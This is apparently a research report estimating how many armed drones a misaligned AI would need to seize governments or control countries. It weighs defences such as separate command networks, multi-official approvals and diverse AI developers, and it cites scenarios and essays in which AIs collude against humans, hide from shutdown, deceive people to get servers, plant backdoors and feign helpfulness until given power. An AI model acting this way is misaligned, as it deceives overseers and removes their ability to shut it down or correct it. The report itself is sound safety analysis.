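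Whether the projected stock would be large enough is least certain for defeating an army and controlling the United States. The central projection for the US stock passes the low end of both required ranges by the early 2030s but is still well below both central requirements in 2039. The projected stocks are also better suited to fighting an army than to policing a country. A US stock of 7 million would meet the numerical requirement for control, but none of those weapons could make an arrest.

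Even the high projection of 117 million drones in 2039 is about 30% below the central estimate of the number needed to control the whole world, though this gap is much smaller than the error in either number. Controlling every country would also require distributing the drones in proportion to population, while the projected stocks are concentrated in a few countries.

The shortfall is far larger for killing most of humanity. The high projection is nearly 100 times smaller than the central requirement and about nine times smaller than the low end of the range. This makes direct killing by one-way drones the least plausible of the routes, but it does not rule out deaths from famine, disease or nuclear war.

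AI-driven factories could change the last two rows. In the earlier illustration, one country's stock doubles each year, passing 164 million in 2038 and reaching 384 million in 2039. If the doubling continued, the stock would reach 10 billion around 2044. An AI that already ran such factories would not need to take drones from an army, and could build machines better suited to its aims.

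## Whether the total is the right number to watch

Comparing requirements with national stocks assumes that one attacker could use every drone in a country at once. An AI might control only a small part of a stock, and others might use their drones to defend against it. Factories could matter more than stored drones in a long conflict, and a very capable AI might not need existing weapons at all.

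### The share under one control

Suppose 20 military systems have 500,000 drones each, for a total of 10 million, and each system has its own software, command network and update channel. An AI that gained control of one system would have 500,000 drones, or 5% of the total. The central estimate for defeating a great power's armed forces is 5 million drones, which is half the total but ten times as many as the AI would have. If a single country had 2 million drones on one network, an AI that gained control of that network would have four times as many drones as in any of these systems.

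Splitting up the drones does much less to prevent a coup, because 500,000 drones is still 50 times the central estimate of the number needed to seize one government. Splitting them up also gives an AI 20 chances to find a weak system. The table assumes, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of breaking into any one system.

| Arrangement of 10 million drones | Chance of seizing at least 500,000 | Chance of seizing at least 5 million |
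|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 10% |
| 20 systems with nothing in common | 88% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 20 systems with the same flaw | 10% | 10% |

Twenty independent systems make a very large seizure almost impossible, but they make a smaller one more likely than a single system would. The 88% overstates the danger to any particular government, since most of the 20 systems would have no drones near its capital. A country could reduce that danger by keeping only small, separate systems near its capital. Keeping every system below 10,000 drones would require more than 1,000 systems.

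Forethought suggests that orders to military AI pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or require approval from several senior ones, so that no one person can direct enough of it for a coup. Judges might also be able to veto orders. These rules mainly address human plotters and would stop a misaligned AI only if it could not forge the approvals, so the equipment that checks approvals would have to be separate from the AI.

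Forethought also wants militaries to design their systems with AI from several independent developers, so that no developer can hide a secret loyalty in all of them. Buying drones from 20 manufacturers gives little protection if the same AI wrote all their software. That could happen if one developer's AI became much better than the rest at military research, and it reused the same code because everyone was in a hurry. A few flaws might then leave most of the drones open to attack. An attacker could disable some and use the others, without needing to control them all.

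The total still matters because the largest system's share is a fraction of it. If that system keeps 5% of the drones while the total grows from 10 million to 100 million, it goes from 500,000 drones to 5 million. The share can also change faster than the total, since connecting two command networks might take months, while building millions of drones takes years. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would be a step towards unified control. A large total is therefore safer on separate networks than on one, but only while the networks stay separate.

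### Whether rival stocks cancel out

If an AI took over one of the 20 systems, humans would still have 9.5 million drones in the other 19. If all the drones were of equal quality, the human side would be 361 (19²) times as strong under Lanchester's square law. Doubling every stock would not change that ratio. On this view, a world with 20 million drones is no more dangerous than one with 10 million, because most of the added drones would belong to defenders.

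That calculation suits machines that fight each other, but the projected stocks consist of one-way drones that mostly attack targets on the ground. If two neighbouring countries each have 10,000 FPV drones near the other's capital, both governments are in danger, because neither side's drones stop the other's. Offsetting an attack takes interceptors, which a count of attack drones leaves out.

Even interceptors may not help much until there are a lot of them. Suppose a capital has 50 sites to protect, and each interceptor can stop one attacking drone. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread their interceptors evenly. At most 1,000 drones can operate at a site at once, and the attacker sends that many to each site it chooses.

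| Drones on each side | Interceptors at each site | Sites attacked | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 4,500 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 25 | 12,500 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

Equal growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can concentrate on weakly defended sites, and then helps the defenders once they can cover every site fully. The zero in the last row is optimistic because an attacker could send drones in waves and use up the interceptors at one site before more arrived.

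Two drone swarms of equal size could still be badly mismatched. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models one swarm defending against another and finds that if the defenders' weapons fall short of a certain range, the attacking swarm is as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. This result applies only to the flight and attrition equations in that model.

Research has not settled whether autonomy favours attackers in general. *Swords and Shields* notes that it can improve both drone swarms and the defences against them, so the overall effect depends on which uses matter most. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues write that most writers have assumed, without testing it, that new technologies make attacking easier. The case that attackers have the advantage is clearer in other fields. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues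 that they have large advantages in biology and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed. This matters for drones too, because an AI could attack the defenders' software instead of their interceptors.

Rival stocks offset each other least if one AI model runs systems on several sides. Suppose three rival powers have 1 million drones each. An AI that controls one power's drones faces 2 million others. If copies of that AI run all three fleets and cooperate, they control all 3 million drones and no rival fleet opposes them.

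Different AIs could also cooperate. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2022 that a balance of power between companies or governments gives little protection if their AIs are willing to work together (*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Cold Takes).

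Karnofsky has since put more weight on how hard that might be. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. He still thought humans would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

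*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a more detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a mixed result. In it, a misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. It then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and many nations put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. It plants backdoors in the military software of governments that refuse.

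Even then, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space. The main obstacle to a takeover is a better-aligned American AI with far more computing power, which suggests that having different AIs on different sides protects people more than equal numbers of drones would. The 10% is part of a story and not a forecast, but the group that wrote it takes AI takeover very seriously.

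Rival drones can also defend people only if their owners know whom to fight. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that when many AI systems and humans interact in a war, failures become harder to notice, diagnose and stop. They call this the most speculative part of their argument about loss of control, and note that AI-assisted monitoring could make failures easier to notice. If several AI-run fleets began firing within minutes of each other, each government might assume that a rival state had attacked. The other 19 systems in the example might then fight each other while the AI kept its 500,000 drones in reserve.

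An estimate should therefore subtract rival drones only if they can stop an attack and run on different AI. It should also add up the drones that each AI model controls across all countries. If the same model runs 10% of the drones in ten countries, no national count will show how many it could use.

### Stock or monthly output

The size of a stock is a poor guide to a long conflict when production runs at wartime rates. The table uses the central estimates for the end of 2026. The US output figure is the Drone Dominance manufacturers' highest delivery rate in the summer, so it excludes other purchases.

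| | Stock | Monthly output | Months of output needed to equal the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35,000 | 5,000 | 7 |
| China | 200,000 | 11,000 | 18 |
| Russia | 550,000 | 420,000 | 1.3 |
| Ukraine | 550,000 | 540,000 | 1 |

Ukraine's factories deliver as many drones in a month as its armed forces hold. An enemy that destroyed the whole stock but left the factories alone would gain only a few weeks. China's known or likely deliveries, by contrast, are small compared with its stock. But China could probably increase its output more than any other country, so its current output is a poor guide to what it would produce in a long war.

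A country with fewer drones can overtake one with more if it makes them faster. Suppose one side starts with 2 million drones and makes 50,000 a month, while the other starts with 500,000 and makes 400,000 a month. After a little over four months, the second side will have had more drones in total. If the fighting ends in the first month, the larger starting stock matters more.

Many takeover attempts would be decided that quickly. A coup might succeed or fail within hours or days, before new drones could arrive. Stocks will also be larger relative to output if armies return to peacetime buying. In the central projection for 2039, the world has 17 million drones and produces about 540,000 a month, so the stock equals 31 months of output. Governments could expand production during a war, but they would depend on stored drones for much longer than Ukraine does now.

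Control of the factories also matters. A drone in a depot may need only an order to launch, but a factory needs workers, parts, electricity and transport, all of which people can withhold. As long as people ran the factories, high output would therefore help them more than it would help a misaligned AI, because they could replace the drones the AI had seized or destroyed.

Automation could reverse that advantage. Forethought observes that building a large military force is slow and hard to hide today because it takes so many people. It describes a scenario in which a company replaces its staff with AI and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. A misaligned AI in charge of such factories could do the same without the chief executive, even if the stock of weapons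 was zero the day before it started.

Output matters most for holding a population under control. An occupation of the United States would need an estimated 8.2 million replacements a year, more than the 6.5 million drones that the whole world receives in the central projection for 2039.

### Whether a very capable AI needs existing weapons

Karnofsky (2022) considers whether AIs with roughly human abilities could overthrow humanity if they cooperated to do so. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research better weapons.

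Karnofsky argues that AIs could keep running even if people tried to switch off their servers. They could recruit human allies, through deception, threats or genuine promises, to rent property and servers for them. They could also hide inside a company's computers while appearing to do their normal work. From a safe base they could build factories, design weapons or have humans unknowingly make robots that the AIs could later control. If AIs can do all this, the number of drones in army depots hardly matters to whether they could take over.

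In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky now considers the risks from cyberattacks and persuasion overrated. Past cyberattacks on infrastructure have done little lasting damage, because operators usually restart the equipment by hand within hours. Political campaigns have spent heavily on persuasion but found few methods that change many votes. He considers research and development much more important, because humans would start a conflict with most of the resources and the advantage of defending, and smaller attackers have overcome such advantages in the past through better technology.

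His doubts about hacking apply only partly to drones. A country can recover from a few hours without electricity, but a few hours of control over 10,000 armed drones might be enough to kill a government's leaders. Past attacks by human hackers are also weak evidence about what a much more skilled AI hacker could do, and an AI that already runs a fleet would not need to hack it.

Karnofsky himself suggests that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing hostile. It could be helpful and honest until people put it in charge of more and more. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, an AI could plausibly launch a coup but waits, because humans might still be able to shut it down. It gains influence through ordinary lobbying and good advice. Such an AI would not need existing weapons at first, but people might hand them over anyway.

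The case for counting weapons is that they reduce the ability an AI needs to take over. Even the 2022 essay says that AIs already operating many drones could find it "pretty straightforward" to defend territory. Large numbers of AI copies would also make simple drones more useful. If there were 300 million copies, less than 6% of them would be enough to pilot all 17 million drones projected for 2039, with one copy per drone. The number of human crews would no longer limit how many drones could fly at once, although drones without terminal guidance would still need a radio or cable link.

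How much existing weapons matter depends on how much sooner an AI could take control of them than design and build better ones. If it could take control of them in 2031 but not build better ones until 2034, existing weapons would bring the danger forward by three years. If it gained both abilities in the same month, they would make almost no difference.

That gap could be short. Karnofsky estimates a chance of about 50% that, once AIs match human AI researchers, the next six to 12 months will bring as much progress as several earlier years. An AI might then go from needing an army's drones to designing its own weapons within a year. But making those weapons would still require factories, and building factories without human help could take much longer. Existing drones are most dangerous while an AI is capable enough to use them but cannot yet replace them.

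### Four figures to report beside the total

An estimator should report the share of weapons under a single controller, the share that can act without a radio link, monthly production and the size of the remaining human-operated force. The table gives central estimates or ranges for the end of 2026 where the evidence allows. It uses the number of active-duty troops as a proxy for the human-operated force, which nobody has measured directly.

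| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total attack drones | 35,000 | 200,000 | 550,000 |
| Largest share under one control | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Able to act without a radio link | 6,500–20,000 | 25,000–100,000 | 55,000–280,000 |
| Monthly output | 5,000 | 11,000 | 420,000 |
| Active-duty troops | 1.3 million | 2 million | 1.1–1.5 million |

The most important unknown is the share of weapons under one control. To estimate it, an analyst would need to know which drones accept orders or updates from the same source, and which AI model runs them. Two fleets with different commanders should count as one if a single update could reach both. Governments have good reasons to keep the details secret, but an inspector with security clearance could check whether any one system exceeded a size limit without publishing its actual size.

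These figures can distinguish between countries with the same total. Suppose two countries have 1 million drones each. In the first, one system controls 90% of them, and half of those can act without a radio link, which gives an AI up to 450,000 drones that would keep attacking after the link was cut. In the second, the largest system controls 5%, and a fifth of those can act without a link, which gives an AI up to 10,000.

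A count of the human-operated force should include only people who could still fight if the automated systems failed or turned on them. They need weapons that work even if the network is compromised and a way to confirm orders without asking an AI. Forethought describes a coup in which plotters hack the AI system that advises most of the military and use it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Troops who relied on that system might never join the fight.

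Replacing soldiers with machines could also make a takeover easier, even if the stock didn't grow. The central estimate of about 5 million drones to defeat a great power assumed a force of 1.3 million people. If automation reduced that force to 130,000 and the AI controlled the machines that replaced the rest, the same calculation would put the number of drones needed at about 470,000. In the central projection, the US stock passes that number in 2030.
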